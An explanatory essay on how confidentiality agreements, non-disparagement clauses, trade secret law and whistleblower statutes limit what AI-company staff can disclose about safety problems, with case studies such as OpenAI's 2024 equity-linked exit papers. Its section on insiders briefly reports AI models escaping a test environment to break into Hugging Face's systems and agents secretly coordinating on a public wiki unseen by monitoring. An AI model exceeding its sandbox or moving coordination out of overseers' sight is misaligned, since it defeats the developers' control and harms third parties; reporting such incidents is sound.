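# Confidentiality agreements, trade secret law and whistleblower protection at AI companies

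## Why safety information stays inside AI companies

People who work at the companies that build the most capable AI systems, such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, usually learn of safety problems before anyone outside does. What they can say about those problems, and to whom, depends on the contracts they signed, trade secret law and how much pay they can afford to lose. Whistleblower laws give them some protection by forbidding employers to punish people for certain reports to certain recipients. But legislators wrote most of these laws to address fraud, workplace hazards or government misconduct, and many warnings about AI don't fit them well.

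### What insiders can see

A company can use a new model in its own research before the public knows the model exists. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) examines models that do privileged work inside a developer, such as writing research code, generating training data or running safety evaluations. A faulty or compromised model doing this work could skew safety research or corrupt the data used to train later models. Outsiders mostly do not know how long such models run without human direction, what share of changes to the training process human experts review, or whether anyone has checked that a model cannot fool the company's monitoring. Californian and European rules already require some reporting on internal use, but Charnock and colleagues point out that the rules do not specify what developers should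 disclose. Companies volunteer some of this information. Before releasing its Mythos model, for instance, Anthropic published the model's test scores and described a large increase in its hacking ability.

Readers of published test results see only the scores the company chose to include. The staff who ran the tests know what other tests they ran, how hard they tried to bring out dangerous behaviour, and whether the published summary matches what they found.

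Incidents can come to light late or by luck. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models undergoing a hacking test had escaped their test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, Booth (2026) quoted an OpenAI employee as saying that "internally, related incidents have been happening for a while". The employee also described a security weakness that outsiders could not see: OpenAI ran models under evaluation on a separate system that it did not monitor by default. According to Booth, OpenAI had no legal duty to report the break-in because state incident-reporting laws apply only to far more serious events.

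Another case surfaced that September. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly ran their own message board* (Nolan, 2026) reported that OpenAI's agents had used a German wiki to coordinate with one another and that the company stayed quiet about it for weeks. Two outside researchers found some 15,000 edits by searching the open web. OpenAI already knew of the incident, which dated from May, according to *Nobody's monitoring caught OpenAI's German wiki breakout* (Stan, 2026). The company then confirmed the incident and promised a framework for disclosing such events, according to *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* (Constantin, 2026). The researchers could find the edits because the agents had left them on a public website, but outsiders have no such way to find an incident that stays on a company's own network.

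It is probably even harder to tell when a company has broken its own promises. Large developers publish safety frameworks, which set out the dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if they find them. Anyone can read a framework, but only someone who was there can compare it with what happened in the week before a launch.

### Contracts, pay and dismissal

New employees normally sign a confidentiality agreement, also called a non-disclosure agreement or NDA, in which they promise not to reveal specified information. A non-disparagement clause is a promise not to criticise the company, and it can cover even true statements and facts that are already public. Bullock and Arnold (2025) write in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* that the papers OpenAI pressed departing staff to sign until May 2024 would have barred them indefinitely from criticising the company, even on the basis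 of public information.

Pay gives employees a reason to make and keep such promises. AI companies pay their staff partly in shares or share-like units, which employees earn in instalments over several years. The part already earned is called vested equity. A company that can cancel or freeze it can still put pressure on people who have left. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who resigned from OpenAI in 2024, risked nearly $2 million by refusing to sign.

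Trade secret law applies alongside the contracts. A trade secret is information that has economic value because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable measures to keep secret. Training methods and the design of an unreleased model can qualify.

Employees who raise safety concerns also risk losing their jobs. Most employment in the United States is at will, so an employer may dismiss someone at any time, for any reason or none, unless a law or contract rules out that reason. An employee fired for raising an alarm therefore has to find a law that forbids it, and whistleblower statutes are the main candidates. These statutes forbid punishment only for certain reports, called protected disclosures. Whether a report qualifies depends on its content, its recipient and the reporter's belief. The reporter does not have to be right. The common standard is reasonable belief, which Ganz and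 Koch (2026), in *AI Whistleblowing Law*, explain as what a reasonable person of similar expertise would believe in the same circumstances.

Retaliation is punishment for a protected disclosure. Besides dismissal, Ganz and Koch count punitive transfers, harassment, reduced duties or hours, withheld promotions, lost benefits and threats of any of these. The many AI researchers who are not US citizens can also lose their visas if they lose their jobs.

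Employers seldom say that they dismissed someone for giving a safety warning, so the two sides often dispute the motive. An employer can instead cite a breach of the same confidentiality rule that restricts such warnings. After OpenAI dismissed three employees in October 2026, they said that the company had punished them for being outspoken about safety, while OpenAI said that they had mishandled sensitive information (Huo, 2026, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*).

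### Dangerous but legal

Most whistleblower laws protect reports of illegal conduct, but much of what worries AI researchers breaks no law. Bullock and Arnold, of the legal think tank LawAI, give a hypothetical example. A company trains a model that outperforms its rivals. A routine internal evaluation then shows that a user who made some effort to bypass the model's safeguards could get it to plan and carry out cyberattacks that cause tens of millions of dollars in damage and cripple critical infrastructure. Under pressure to release the model, the company adds protections that its own staff think are easy to bypass, and publicly misdescribes the test results. It then fires an employee who confidentially reported the real results to a suitable government agency.

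Bullock and Arnold think that a determined prosecutor might win a conviction against the company after a disaster, since some American criminal statutes are very broad. But when the employee has to decide whether to report, before any disaster, it is highly uncertain whether the company has broken the law. On their reading of the law in mid-2025, it was doubtful that the employee would have had any remedy.

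Ben Gantt, a Harvard law student writing for the labour law blog *OnLabor*, gives the example of an employee who learned early on that a chatbot could foster emotional attachment in its users and contribute to psychotic episodes. That is a danger to public health, but it would be hard to name a statute that the company had violated.

Some workers outside AI companies already have broader whistleblower protection. The United States has no single federal whistleblower law, as Sayidali and colleagues note. Federal employees may report a "substantial and specific danger" to the public even if nobody has broken a rule. Private-sector workers are generally protected only when they report particular kinds of wrongdoing, and most state laws, though not New York's, require a legal violation. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) also found that protection is generally stronger in the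 public sector, although private companies build most of the large models. As a private-sector precedent, Bullock and Arnold point to railroad workers, who can report hazardous safety conditions.

Legislatures can narrow this gap by requiring safety tests, because skipping a required test is a violation that an employee can report. SB 53, California's AI transparency law of 2025, also protects some reports of catastrophic danger. But if the law protected reports of any feared harm, an employee who had merely lost an argument over a product could claim protection for taking company documents. The words "substantial and specific" are meant to prevent this, and Bullock and Arnold expect that they would also exclude highly speculative fears about future systems. That exclusion is awkward for AI, since some of the gravest warnings concern models that do not exist yet.

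### The "Right to Warn" letter

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies made this complaint in an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven were from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind. Six signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee to give his name. The prominent AI scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

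The signatories argued that AI companies hold much non-public information about what their systems can do and how well their safeguards work, but have only weak duties to share it with governments and none to share it with civil society. Without effective oversight, employees were among the few people who could hold the companies to account. The signatories wrote that "broad confidentiality agreements" kept them from voicing concerns to anyone except the companies that might be failing to address them. They added that ordinary whistleblower protection did not help because it focuses on illegal activity, and many of the risks were not yet regulated.

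They asked companies to commit to four things:

1. To make and enforce no agreement that forbids criticism over risks, and not to punish such criticism by interfering with vested equity or other earned benefits.
2. To set up a verifiably anonymous way for current and former staff to raise concerns with the board, with regulators and with a suitable independent organisation.
3. To support open criticism, including in public, so long as staff protect trade secrets and other intellectual property.
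4. Not to retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

The fourth request is the most demanding for a company, and the signatories qualified it. They accepted that employees should not release confidential information unnecessarily, and that once an adequate anonymous process existed, employees should raise concerns there first. Until then, employees should remain free to go to the public. The letter leaves open who decides whether a process is adequate or has failed, and a company and a worried employee are likely to disagree about this.

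These were also requests for voluntary commitments, which do not change the law. OpenAI had by then promised not to enforce its exit terms, but as Bullock and Arnold observe, nothing stopped it or a competitor from proposing similar ones later. More than two years later, some DeepMind employees in London still had contracts that barred them from criticising Google even after leaving, according to International Business Times' *Google AI Researchers Want Google to Remove Contract Clauses* (2026). Google replied that it does not enforce the restriction against former staff and has changed the terms for new ones, but the employees want it removed from existing contracts. Wilkins (2026) reports in *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* that dozens of them joined an internal discussion of the clause, and that one argued that even an unenforceable clause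 serves "to basically intimidate people".

### What companies have good reason to keep secret

Some of this secrecy protects the public as well as the company. A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who copies them can run the model without paying to train it and without the safeguards the company runs alongside it. Criminals and foreign intelligence services have an obvious interest in stealing them. A detailed public account of how a company protects its weights would help a thief, even if it was written to expose poor security.

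A more ordinary reason for secrecy is concern about rivals. Charnock and colleagues note that figures on how a company divides its computing power can reveal its research strategy, or a new training run well before release. They also warn that if other developers learned that a company had moved much of its computing power to internal research, this could push them to speed up their own.

User privacy can keep safety information inside a company because evidence of misuse often consists of people's conversations with a chatbot. Other details are dangerous to publish, such as the prompts that got a model to give weapons advice or the blind spots of a monitoring system. In its safety framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Microsoft promises to publish information on a model's capabilities and risk classification "with care taken to minimize information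 hazards" and to protect commercially sensitive information.

These are strong reasons against publishing details, but much weaker reasons to keep a regulator from learning that a problem exists. Charnock and colleagues propose that developers give the public summaries and share sensitive material with regulators or trusted third parties, in some cases under an NDA. The confidentiality agreement would then let more people see the material. They also mention another motive for secrecy, which is that a company may attract scrutiny if it admits how little humans supervise its models. That scrutiny would be a burden for the company, but it is hard to see why the law should protect the company from it.

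### Four audiences for a disclosure

An employee who finds a problem can report it to managers, the government, an outside evaluator or the public. Whether the law protects the employee from dismissal can depend on whom they tell, even when the facts are the same.

An employee who reports a safety concern to managers rarely breaches a confidentiality agreement, because the information stays inside the company. The report can still end the employee's career, and the law does not always protect them. Safety testers report problems as part of their ordinary work, and Ganz and Koch warn that an employer may argue that the testers were "merely doing their job" and so made no protected disclosure.

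Government here means regulators, law enforcement, attorneys general and legislators. Whistleblower law mostly concerns reports to these officials, who can keep a document confidential while they act on it. But they may not be able to act. Ganz and Koch want any agency that receives reports about AI to have access to technical experts and the power to act on what it learns.

Outside evaluators are independent organisations that test AI companies' models or review their safety claims. They can understand a technical warning quickly. Charnock and colleagues recount that a staff member of the evaluator METR spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. But evaluators see only what a company agrees to show them. They are also not among the recipients that whistleblower statutes usually name, which are the employee's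 managers and public officials.

Public disclosure, whether through a journalist or an online post, reaches the most people and has the least legal protection. Bullock and Arnold note that the main federal bill on AI whistleblowers would not cover reports to the media or to watchdog groups. International standards protect going public when the danger is urgent or grave, or when wrongdoing persists and nobody deals with it. Ganz and Koch want stronger whistleblower protection in almost every other respect, but they advise American legislators against adding this protection because it would have no precedent in the United States.

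## What confidentiality and non-disparagement contracts forbid, and when courts enforce them

### The agreement at hiring

The confidentiality agreement that new staff sign at an AI company usually also gives the employer ownership of what they invent on the job. It normally lists many kinds of information as confidential. At xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, the list includes "trade secrets, proprietary technology, inventions" and ideas, according to PPC Land's *xAI sues former engineer for allegedly stealing ChatGPT-beating technology*. Almost any such list would cover unpublished results from a safety test.

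The duty of secrecy continues after the job ends. Beck Reed Riden's *xAI Files Amended Complaint Against OpenAI* describes xAI agreements that forbid former employees from keeping or disclosing company material. Many confidentiality clauses have no end date and stop covering a piece of information only once it becomes public without anyone breaking a promise. Employees receive no separate payment for agreeing to this, and courts generally treat the job itself as enough in exchange.

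An employer that suspects a breach can ask a court for an injunction, which is an order to do or stop doing something, and for damages to cover its losses. xAI's *Complaint* (2025) against Xuechen Li, a former engineer, first alleges breach of the hiring agreement and of a certificate linked to the end of his employment, then trade secret theft, unlawful computer access and fraud. The Northern District of California's *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* restricted Li before any trial had established what he took. Li was not a whistleblower, but a company could seek the same kind of order against an employee who took safety records to a reporter, and the employee would have to argue that the motive matters.

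Damages are probably the smaller threat in a safety case, because a company would struggle to calculate how much an embarrassing test result cost it. Legal fees alone could still ruin an individual. Many employment contracts also send disputes to arbitration, where a private decision-maker replaces the judge and hearings are usually closed to the public.

### Internal information policies

A company's information policy sets the daily rules on which documents are restricted, who may open them, and who may talk to journalists or outside researchers. Employees rarely negotiate these rules and get nothing in return for following them, and the company can change them at any time. The rules mostly stop applying when an employee leaves, though the hiring agreement still covers whatever that person learned.

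Companies usually penalize a breach by dismissing the employee, which requires no court order. OpenAI cited its rules on sensitive information when it dismissed the three safety researchers in October 2026.

Federal labour law puts some limit on such policies. The National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), which enforces that law in private companies, set a test for workplace rules in *Stericycle* (2023). According to *A New NLRB Majority* (2026), by the law firm Taft, a rule is presumptively unlawful under this test if a reasonable employee who depends on the job could read it as discouraging the exercise of labour rights. Taft expects the Board's new majority to adopt a less strict test.

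### The separation agreement

Some employees sign a third document when they leave. In return for severance pay, they give up legal claims and often promise not to disclose confidential information or criticise the company. One ordinary reason companies want these promises is that dismissals are often bitter, and a company that answers a former employee's public accusations may have to reveal personal details or risk a lawsuit.

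Under the standard arrangement, someone who refuses to sign loses only money they had not yet earned. OpenAI's exit papers before May 2024 were unusual because people who refused to sign could lose vested equity. Few people turn down severance even under the standard arrangement. KTNV reported that Meta laid off 7,511 US employees between August 2022 and February 2023, and that 7,236 of them, about 96%, signed an agreement that gave them more severance in exchange for limits on speaking publicly.

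Confidentiality and non-disparagement promises can last for life. An employee who breaks one may have to repay severance or pay a sum fixed in the contract, which the company can collect without proving its loss. Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director at Facebook, signed a separation agreement in 2017. When her critical memoir, *Careless People*, came out in March 2025, Meta went to an emergency arbitrator, who within days ordered her to stop promoting the book and disparaging the company. The order rested on the contract, so Meta did not have to prove that anything in the book was false. Her agreement reportedly set damages at $50,000 for each breach. Her publisher had made no such promise and kept selling the book.

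### Why non-disparagement reaches further

A confidentiality clause restricts what people can disclose based on where the information came from. Someone bound only by confidentiality can read a company's published safety report and call the tests inadequate, since the report is public and the judgement is the reader's own. The same remark can breach a non-disparagement clause, which restricts statements based on their effect on the company's reputation. Truth is a defence to defamation, but not by itself to a claim that someone broke a promise not to criticise.

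Non-disparagement clauses can be very broad. Sidley's *U.S. Employers Need to Reconsider Use of Confidentiality and Nondisparagement Provisions* (2023) reproduces the terms that McLaren Macomb, a Michigan hospital, gave to workers it had furloughed. The workers promised never to make statements to the hospital's employees or the public "which could disparage or harm the image of Employer" or of its affiliates, directors and staff. Because of the word "could", the hospital would not need to show that a statement caused any harm.

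Some agreements are themselves secret. The hospital's workers could reveal the terms if a court or agency compelled them to, but that exception does not obviously cover a worker who volunteers a complaint. Under OpenAI's old exit terms, even acknowledging the agreement was a breach, according to a Vox report that Willison (2024) quotes. Employers commonly justify this secrecy by saying it stops departing staff from comparing severance payments. But when nobody knows that former employees have promised not to criticise a company, their silence looks like approval, and journalists and regulators can't tell whom to ask.

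Anthropic acknowledged in 2024 that it had included non-disparagement terms by default in severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States. It said it had never tied them to vested equity and had been removing them since 1 June. It also said some past agreements were unclear about whether people could mention the clause. A former employee disputed this, saying their agreement had explicitly barred them from discussing its existence or terms. Anthropic then confirmed that anyone who had signed such a clause was free to say so, whatever the agreement required. It promised not to enforce old clauses against people raising safety concerns, but this left unclear whether it would enforce them against other criticism. It did release at least one former employee from the clause entirely.

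The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, its framework for managing the risks of its models, turns the promise into a standing commitment. Any non-disparagement clause the company offers must leave people free to raise safety concerns and to disclose that the clause exists. This is better than a promise not to enforce, since an employee who reads the contract will see the exception. But the commitment doesn't cover confidentiality. A former employee could call Anthropic's testing careless but might still breach the hiring agreement by disclosing the unpublished results behind that criticism. The company can also change the policy with its board's approval.

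The clause that some Google DeepMind staff in London want removed is in their employment contract, so it binds even people who never accepted severance. Google's assurance that it won't enforce the clause is weaker than Anthropic's present commitment, because the clause stays in the contract.

### The public-policy defence

Courts sometimes refuse to enforce a contract that someone has signed, and the main general defence is public policy. Under the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, a summary of contract law that American judges often follow, a term is unenforceable if legislation makes it so, or if a public policy against enforcing it clearly outweighs the interest in enforcing it. The First Amendment is little help, because it restrains the government and leaves private employers free to ask for silence.

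The defence works best for people who report suspected illegality to the authorities. In *EEOC v. Astra USA* (1996), a federal appeals court refused to let a drug company use settlement agreements to stop workers from talking to the agency that was investigating sexual harassment there.

Courts are less likely to protect whistleblowers who copy documents in bulk. Mary Cafasso copied almost eleven gigabytes of files from her employer, a General Dynamics subsidiary, and argued that she needed them for a lawsuit over fraud against the government. In *Cafasso v. General Dynamics C4 Systems* (2011), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, saw some merit in a public-policy exception for whistleblowers but held her liable for breach of contract because she had taken far more than she could justify. An AI researcher who copies one evaluation report is in a better position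 than one who downloads a whole project folder.

The defence is much less certain when the danger an employee discloses involves no illegal conduct. Judges look for public policy mainly in statutes and earlier decisions, and a researcher who fears a reckless but legal release may have neither to cite. Employees also find out whether the defence works only after they have spoken. If the dispute goes to arbitration, the arbitrator decides whether the defence applies, and courts seldom reopen the decision.

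Employees can also sue on public policy grounds. California allows claims over dismissals that violate a fundamental public policy, and *Complaint Kim v. xAI and SpaceX* (2026) includes one alongside two claims for retaliation under the state's labour code. Such a claim challenges the dismissal but does not cancel the confidentiality agreement.

### Laws written for harassment and discrimination

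The #MeToo movement led to two statutes that restrict confidentiality and non-disparagement clauses. One of them, the federal Speak Out Act of 2022, makes these clauses unenforceable in disputes over sexual assault or sexual harassment, but only if the parties agreed to them before the dispute arose. The Act does not apply to warnings about a dangerous AI model.

California's Silenced No More Act, in force since January 2022, covers all workplace harassment and discrimination, including that based on race, age or disability. It also requires any non-disparagement clause in a separation agreement to carry a notice that the employee may still discuss unlawful acts in the workplace, including "any other conduct that you have reason to believe is unlawful".

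Those words might help an AI employee whose company has broken a safety law. If a Californian developer violated SB 53 by publishing a false account of its risk testing, a former employee could argue that this was an unlawful act in the workplace and that no separation agreement could stop them from discussing it. The argument is plausible, but a company would reply that the legislature meant harassment and similar abuses. The act also still lets employers protect trade secrets and other confidential information that does not involve unlawful acts, so it does not help someone who warns about a danger that breaks no law. SB 53 has its own ban on certain contracts.

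### Labour law after *McLaren Macomb*

An employer can violate federal labour law simply by offering some of these clauses. Section 7 of the National Labor Relations Act gives employees the right to act together over their working conditions, whether or not they have a union. McLaren Macomb furloughed eleven workers and then discussed severance with them directly. It did both without consulting their union (*McLaren Macomb v. NLRB*, Sixth Circuit). In February 2023 the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB) ruled that offering the workers such broad clauses was itself illegal, whether or not they signed or the employer enforced the terms (Thompson Coburn, 2026). The Sixth Circuit upheld the Board's order in 2024 without deciding whether the Board had been right to drop its older, more lenient test.

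An NLRB judge applied the ruling to Meta's layoff agreements in July 2024. Meta had included a savings clause, a sentence meant to preserve employees' legal rights, but LCW's *Sections of Separation Agreement Were Overly Broad Despite Savings Clause* reports that the judge found it insufficient. He ordered Meta to stop using the overly broad clauses and to post a notice that it would no longer enforce them. The Board cannot fine employers, so a company that tries such a clause mainly risks having to drop it.

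The ruling may not last much longer. In February 2025 the Board's acting general counsel, its chief prosecutor, withdrew the guidance on enforcing it, although Venable's *Will the NLRB Revisit McLaren Macomb?* (2026) notes that such guidance does not bind the Board. In April 2026 the Board unanimously applied the ruling in a case against Prime Communications, but two of the three members were open to reconsidering it, according to the NLRB's summary (2026). By tradition the Board needs three votes to overturn a precedent, and Republicans gained a third member only on 7 August, according to Taft.

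Later that month the general counsel, Crystal Carey, put *McLaren Macomb* first on a list of precedents she was waiting to challenge. She has already asked the Board to overrule it in *Valley Radiology*, according to Foley's *A New NLRB Roadmap for Reversing McLaren Macomb* (2026). The employer in that case had offered to forgive the rest of a doctor's signing-bonus loan if she waived various employment rights, according to the judge's decision (NLRB, 2026). On 23 September the new majority overturned a different 2023 precedent, Littler's *NLRB Returns to Mixed-Motive Standard for Punishment of Employee Misconduct* (2026) reports. By early December the Board had apparently not ruled on Carey's request, so *McLaren Macomb* remained the law.

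Even while it stands, the ruling is poorly suited to protecting AI safety staff. Section 7 does not cover supervisors, whom the act defines as people who use their own judgement to hire, dismiss, discipline or direct others. The head of a safety team, who may know the most about a model's faults, would often count as a supervisor. Section 7 also excludes independent contractors and staff employed abroad.

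Section 7 protects speech about working conditions, but most safety warnings are about the product. In *Jefferson Standard* (1953), technicians at a television station handed out leaflets attacking its programmes without mentioning their labour dispute, and the Supreme Court upheld their firing. A researcher who warns that a model can help people build weapons seems to be in a similar position and may not be protected. One who joins colleagues in complaining that managers punish testers for finding faults has a much better case.

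### A contract void for regulators can still bind for the press

A clause that cannot stop an employee from going to a regulator is usually not void as a whole, so it may still stop them from giving the same account to a newspaper. Courts can strike out the unlawful part of a contract and enforce the rest. They protect reports to an agency because it can investigate without showing the company's secrets to competitors. The company has a stronger argument that it needed the promise of confidentiality when the employee goes to a newspaper.

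Legislation and regulations also often treat reports to the government differently from disclosures to the public. SEC Rule 21F-17 forbids companies from obstructing reports to the federal securities regulator but does not mention journalists. *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali et al., 2026) explains that the main federal bill on AI whistleblowers would stop an employer from enforcing an NDA against someone who had made a protected disclosure. The paper recommends that Congress extend the bill to public disclosure where other reporting has failed or would be futile, or where the danger is imminent and serious.

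Wynn-Williams's case is an example of the split. In April 2025, about four weeks after the arbitrator's order, she testified about Meta before a Senate subcommittee, though she still could not promote her book.

The exceptions depend mostly on the subject. Section 7 can protect employees who talk to the press about their working conditions, and the Silenced No More Act does not limit who may hear about unlawful acts in the workplace. The remedy can also extend to other subjects. The Meta judge based his ruling on labour rights, but he ordered the company to stop enforcing the clauses altogether. If that order stands, it also benefits former employees who want to criticise Meta's products.

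News organisations that publish a source's account may be sued for inducing the source to break a contract. In 1995 CBS held back an interview with Jeffrey Wigand, who had been a tobacco executive, because its lawyers feared such a suit from his former employer, Brown & Williamson. CBS broadcast the full interview in February 1996, after *The Wall Street Journal* had published testimony that Wigand gave in a lawsuit against the industry.

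## Equity as a means of silencing staff: OpenAI in 2024

In May 2024 Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who together led OpenAI's research on controlling very capable AI, resigned in the same week. Leike's first public message was only "I resigned". Outsiders speculated about why they had left, but hardly any former employee would explain. Piper (2024), in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t*, gave a reason for the silence. OpenAI's exit papers imposed a lifetime ban on criticizing the company and forbade signers to admit that the ban existed. Employees who refused to sign, or who signed and later spoke, could lose their vested equity.

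### The exit papers

Piper's follow-up, which Vox published on 22 May, drew on hundreds of pages of leaked documents, of which three kinds were the most important.

| Document | What it provided | Who signed for OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Separation letter | Leavers had to sign a release of legal claims within 60 days to keep their vested units | Jason Kwon, chief strategy officer, and Diane Yoon, vice president of people |
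| Confidentiality and non-disparagement agreement | Leavers promised silence and in return kept only the equity they had already earned | Brad Lightcap, chief operating officer |
| Incorporation documents of the company that handled staff equity, 10 April 2023 | Vested units vanished without a release in 60 days; OpenAI could cut a dismissed employee's vested units to zero and decide who took part in share sales | Sam Altman, chief executive |

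In two cases that Vox reviewed, the offer expired after seven days, not 60. One employee asked for another week to study the papers, and a company representative replied that the agreement required a signature within seven days. Another asked for two more weeks and was told that not signing "could impact your equity". A week is very little time to find a lawyer, especially for long documents about an unusual kind of equity.

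### Cancelling units and blocking their sale

OpenAI had two ways to pressure departing employees. It could threaten to cancel their vested units, or it could let them keep the units but stop them from selling.

The threat to block sales works because OpenAI is a private company. Google employees can sell shares on the stock market on any trading day, but OpenAI staff mostly have to wait for a tender offer, in which the company arranges for investors to buy units from current and former employees. Someone shut out of every tender offer still owns the units but may be unable to sell them for years.

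OpenAI used this threat on at least one person who resisted. After he declined to sign the first agreement and consulted a lawyer, the company sent him new papers. In these it no longer mentioned cancellation, but warned that without a signature he would "not be eligible to participate in future tender events".

Excluding people from equity sales is milder than cancelling their equity, but it was probably the more believable threat. OpenAI could do it quietly, reverse it later, and still truthfully say that it had never taken anyone's equity. Exclusion would also have been harder to fight in court, because an employee can argue that earned units are their property, but their right to take part in a sale that the company organises at its own discretion is less obvious.

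### What Altman said he knew

Altman replied on X on 18 May, the day after Piper's first article. He wrote that OpenAI had never clawed back anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people refused to sign. He acknowledged that the exit papers had contained a provision about cancelling equity, called it embarrassing, and added, "i did not know this was happening and i should have".

Piper disputed that OpenAI's leaders had been unaware of the provision, though not that the company had never cancelled vested units. Kwon told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that the team had noticed it only about a month earlier, but his signature was on a separation letter that plainly stated the 60-day condition. All three signatures on the 2023 incorporation documents were Altman's. When Vox asked how the clauses had got into those documents without his knowledge, the company did not answer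 directly. Its representatives had been citing the equity condition to departing staff that spring.

Altman's signature shows that he formally approved the powers he later disowned, but it does not prove that he read the clauses, since chief executives sign many long documents drafted by lawyers. Fortune (2025) reported that twelve former employees asked in April 2025 to file a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. One of them, Todor Markov, stated in a court declaration that Altman had lied to staff about how much he knew of the company's practices. That is one former employee's account, and the published documents cannot establish what Altman had in mind.

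### What OpenAI changed

Within a week of the first article, OpenAI promised to remove non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and to release former employees from those they had signed, "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual". People who had negotiated a mutual clause, which also bars the company from criticising the employee, remained bound by it. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024), the release covered most past employees. On 23 May the company wrote to them that it had not cancelled any vested units and would not do so, whether or not they had signed the exit papers. The release did not lift the confidentiality agreements that staff had signed when they were hired.

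These promises covered cancellation of equity but left the company's power over sales in place. According to CNBC (2024), a former employee wrote to the company in late May asking whether it would ever exclude people from tender offers or force them to sell at "fair market value". A forced sale pays the holder something but ends their share in any later growth.

OpenAI conceded most of this in June. According to a CNBC report republished by Newsio (2024), the company promised not to enforce any provision that forced such a sale, and to revise its documents. It also stopped excluding former employees who had gone to work for competitors. That exclusion is hard to reconcile with the company's statement to Vox a month earlier that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price "regardless of where they work". Current staff would still have priority if holders wanted to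 sell more than investors had agreed to buy. Fortune (2024) later reported looser rules for the December tender offer.

The reforms did not end the matter, because whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission that summer about OpenAI's agreements.

### Kokotajlo's choice in numbers

Daniel Kokotajlo joined OpenAI as a governance researcher in 2022 and refused to sign the exit paperwork when he resigned in April 2024. He understood from the paperwork and his exchanges with the company that he would lose his vested units after 60 days. He told OpenAI that he thought the policy unethical, and it accepted his decision. His hiring agreement still bound him, so refusing to sign preserved only his freedom to criticise the company.

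Accounts differ on how much Kokotajlo risked. TIME and AIWI, a non-profit that supports people who raise concerns inside AI companies, put it at approximately $2 million. Others have given $1.7 million. Kokotajlo gave no dollar figure in his first statements. He wrote online that the units were hard to value but probably made up at least 85% of his family's net worth, including the units. At 85%, the family would have been left with a similar amount under either estimate. They would have kept about $350,000 of $2.35 million if the units were worth $2 million, or $300,000 of $2 million if the units were worth $1.7 million. Since $1.7 million is exactly 85% of $2 million, some accounts may have confused the value of the units with the family's total wealth.

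OpenAI may never have intended to cancel anybody's units, and a leaver might have guessed as much. The threat could still work. Suppose a leaver with $2 million in units thinks there is only a 5% chance that the company will go through with it. The expected loss from refusing to sign is the probability multiplied by the stake:

0.05 × $2,000,000 = $100,000

Even at a 1% chance, the expected loss is $20,000. Refusing to sign brings no payment to offset that loss, so someone who cared only about money would sign at any probability above zero. At 5%, a person would refuse only if they valued speaking freely at more than $100,000. These probabilities are illustrative, since nobody outside OpenAI knows the real ones.

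Even this understates the pressure, because losing nearly everything hurts more than the average suggests. Economists often assume that well-being rises with the logarithm of wealth, so that each halving of a family's wealth is equally painful. On that assumption, for a family in Kokotajlo's position, a 5% chance of losing 85% of its wealth is as bad as a certain loss of

$2,350,000 × (1 − 0.15^0.05) ≈ $213,000

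which is more than twice the expected loss.

The power to block sales increases the expected loss. If the leaver also sees a 20% chance of exclusion from tender offers, and values units they can't sell at half as much, the expected loss rises by 0.20 × $1,000,000, or $200,000. Exclusion is the milder threat, but it adds more to the expected loss because the leaver considers it more likely.

OpenAI loses nothing as long as people sign, and most did, according to Vox. If nearly everyone signs, the company hardly ever has to decide whether to cancel someone's units. Altman's statement that nobody had lost vested equity can therefore be true and still be poor evidence that the clause did no harm. Kokotajlo seems to have kept his units, since the promise of 23 May covered people who had not signed, but he could not have known in April that he would.

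### Whether the law treats equity as pay

A former employee who sued would have had a decent argument under ordinary contract law that the exit agreement was not binding. A binding promise normally requires something new in exchange, and letting people keep what they have already earned gives them nothing new. OpenAI could have replied that its incorporation documents had always made the units conditional on signing a release. The company withdrew the terms before a court had to decide the question.

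The employee's position would be stronger if equity counted as wages, because California's Labor Code forbids employers to take back wages they have paid. In *Shah v. Skillz Inc* (2024), however, the California Court of Appeal ruled that one form of equity, stock options (rights to buy shares later at a fixed price), does not count as wages.

Gautam Shah worked for Skillz, a mobile gaming company. In January 2018, while negotiating his pay and his future there, he forwarded a confidential business report from his work email to his personal account. Two days later the company searched his email, found the message and dismissed him for cause. The committee that recommended the dismissal never spoke to him. Under the company's equity plan, someone dismissed without cause had three months to exercise vested options, but someone dismissed for cause lost them at once. The plan's definition of cause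 included a material breach of the confidentiality agreement.

Skillz went public in December 2020. Most of Shah's options would have let him buy shares for 34 cents each, and the stock opened at $17.89. A jury found that the company had broken its contracts with him and awarded him more than $11.5 million. The trial judge cut the award to about $4.4 million, and in April 2024 the appeal court set it at $6,694,000. The appeal court based the sum on the share price after the lock-up, the six months following the listing when Skillz staff could not sell their shares.

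But the court also held that options are not wages, because they are contractual rights, not amounts of money. Shah's other claims, for retaliation and wrongful termination, depended on the options being wages, so he lost the chance to recover punitive damages and legal fees.

Shah was not a whistleblower. But an AI researcher who sends a safety report to a personal account could give an employer the same ground for dismissal, and could also lose vested options if the equity plan has a similar clause. Shah got his money back on paper, more than six years after he was fired. His contract also required cause, so the jury could find that Skillz had broken it. OpenAI's 2023 documents allowed it to wipe out a dismissed employee's vested units "at the sole and absolute discretion of the company", which would have given a jury much less basis for finding a breach.

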